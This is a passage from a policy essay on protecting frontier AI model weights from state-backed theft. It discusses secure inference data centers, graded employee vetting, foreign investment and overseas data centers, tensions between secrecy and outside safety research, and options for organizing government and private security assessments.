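RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a version of the enclave built specifically to run trained models. Data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, would help separate its parts. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a center today. That is more encouraging than the state of training systems, but someone still has to build a center and attack it to find out whether the design works.

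Labs could also screen people without requiring clearances. Just Security recommends light checks for most foreign employees, closer checks for those who use unreleased models or run dangerous tests, and the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights. Screeners would look for ties such as regular travel, business interests or contact with a foreign government's agents, instead of relying on nationality alone.

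For people who enter weight enclaves without an escort, the SL5 Task Force is also developing an alternative to its private five-grade system. The alternative would use government investigators and might need a new law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies can help AI companies.

Government help could also ease a legal problem in California, where many labs are based. If an employer uses an outside firm to investigate an applicant, state law requires the employer to disclose the inquiry and let the applicant request the report. This is reasonable in ordinary hiring, but it could warn a spy about what investigators have found. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

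Graded screening doesn't remove every conflict. A Chinese researcher who handles controlled technology may still need an export license, and each application covers only one person. For weapons-related technical data, US policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Screening also can't do much when a foreign government threatens an honest employee's relatives. Limits on copying would help there, because they would apply equally to citizens and foreigners.

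### Foreign investors and data centers abroad

Foreign state-backed funds have also invested in the labs, including Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. DCSA's remedies for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) would allow such investments if the investors' rights were limited enough.

Suppose a friendly state's fund owns 3 percent of Larkspur and has no right to a board seat. A board resolution denying the fund access to the weights and security plans might be enough. If the fund could name a director, Larkspur might need something like a security control agreement that excludes that director from decisions about weight security.

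The exclusion would be harder to apply at Larkspur than at a defense contractor. A radar manufacturer can usually discuss its commercial sales without mentioning its classified work. Larkspur's protected weights are also its main commercial product, so an excluded director could miss much of the board's business. The agreement would have to let the director vote on prices and budgets without seeing network designs, access lists or test results.

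An investor may also have influence that doesn't come from its votes. If the same state supplies Larkspur's computing power, it could threaten to slow the lab's work even if it owned no shares. FOCI reviews already consider contracts and sources of revenue, so a review of labs could include computing agreements. For a listed company such as Anthropic, someone would also need to keep monitoring who bought the shares.

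Data centers abroad are a more direct risk. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would help build a large one in Abu Dhabi. A host government can send police into the building, order local employees to cooperate, or interrupt the power. American inspectors would need permission to visit. The facility clearance system avoids most of these problems by requiring the company to be located in the United States.

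A regulator could let labs run older or less capable models abroad while keeping their best weights at home. The labs would lose some speed and sales in distant markets and would have to decide when a model was old enough to send abroad. The alternative is to make foreign sites secure enough that even the host couldn't extract the weights. RAND's inference design might eventually help, but a hostile host has much more time and physical access than an ordinary thief.

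Training across several countries would be harder still. The *Open Questions* section of the SL5 draft warns that if labs can't secure fast connections between sites, they may have to move large amounts of data on physical media. This would severely limit or rule out training across distant sites.

### Secrecy and outside safety research

Stricter security usually lets fewer people see how a model works. Outside safety researchers need more access, because they may want to examine training records, unreleased versions or even the weights. If the government classified this information, many of them would lose access, and those who kept it might not be allowed to publish their findings.

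A lab can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its managers honestly believe a report would help attackers or just prefer that nobody read it. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, evidence can't be kept secret merely because it is unfavorable. But OpenAI can still limit which supporting evidence becomes public, so readers may have to trust Apollo's conclusions without being able to check them.

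Employees may also become afraid to speak to evaluators. In fall 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may decide not to risk talking to evaluators.

A comparable regime would work better if safety findings were reported separately from security details. A lab could agree in advance that evaluators may publish whether a model behaved dangerously, how they tested it and what they couldn't examine. The lab could still withhold network details and other information useful to thieves. An independent reviewer would settle disputes over redactions by a fixed deadline. Employees could report safety problems to named evaluators without asking a manager first.

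Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. For example, a report explaining how to remove a model's safeguards would help both researchers and criminals. In those cases, a regulator and a few vetted experts could see the details while the public saw only the conclusion.

Software may also let researchers learn more about a lab's models with less direct access to them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing it and without showing the lab the test. So far, it has worked only on small models that the lab doesn't use to serve customers.

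### Three ways to organize the assessments

The government could inspect labs itself, as DCSA inspects contractors, or accredit private assessors, as DoD did for CMMC. It could also combine the two, as DoD planned for CMMC Level 3, by sending its own team to test the defenses that matter most against foreign states. The comparison below is a judgement based on how the contractor systems worked and how labs' circumstances differ from contractors'.

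| | Government inspectors | Accredited private assessors | Private assessors plus government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of state attackers | Good, if intelligence agencies share it | Limited without government briefings | Good where the government tests |
| Financial independence from the lab | Strong | Weak if the lab pays | Strong for the government tests, and depends on funding for the rest |
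| Ability to hire experts | Weak on pay, stronger on access to intelligence staff | Better pay, but more conflicts of interest | Needs only a small government team |
| Freedom from political pressure | Weakest | Better, if officials can't choose the result | Mixed |
| Openness to foreign staff and outside research | Weakest, if the work becomes classified | Strongest | Good if only the top tests are secret |
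| Ease of setting up | Needs legal access and new staff | Needs an accreditation body, standard and legal access | Needs both, with a clear division of work |

Government inspectors would know the most about foreign intelligence services and wouldn't depend on the labs for income. Their main disadvantage is that a lab might not trust them with a list of its weaknesses, especially after Anthropic's dispute with DoD. A law could bar officials from using security findings in unrelated disputes and place the inspectors outside DoD, for example in CAISI. CAISI would then need help from the intelligence agencies.

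Private assessors could begin sooner and might pay enough to attract people from the labs, but the labs could also put pressure on them, including through lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than AI companies and may refuse the riskiest work unless the law protects assessments made in good faith. They also propose an oversight body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Given the problems at The Cyber AB, this body would need to check more than paperwork, perhaps by having a second team repeat some of the assessments.

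The mixed model makes better use of scarce experts. If private assessors did 80 of the 120 person-weeks assumed for each lab and government testers did the other 40, covering eight labs would take about 15 full-time private assessors and about seven full-time government testers. The private team would check access rules, logs, buildings and vetting over several weeks. The government team would then try to reach the weights, using what it knew about foreign states' methods.

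The biggest weakness of splitting the work between private assessors and government testers is the handover between the two teams. The private assessors might assume that the government would find any serious problem, while the government testers might never visit a data center that the private report described as safe. One lead assessor should be responsible for the whole result, and the government team should choose at least some of its targets before seeing the private findings.
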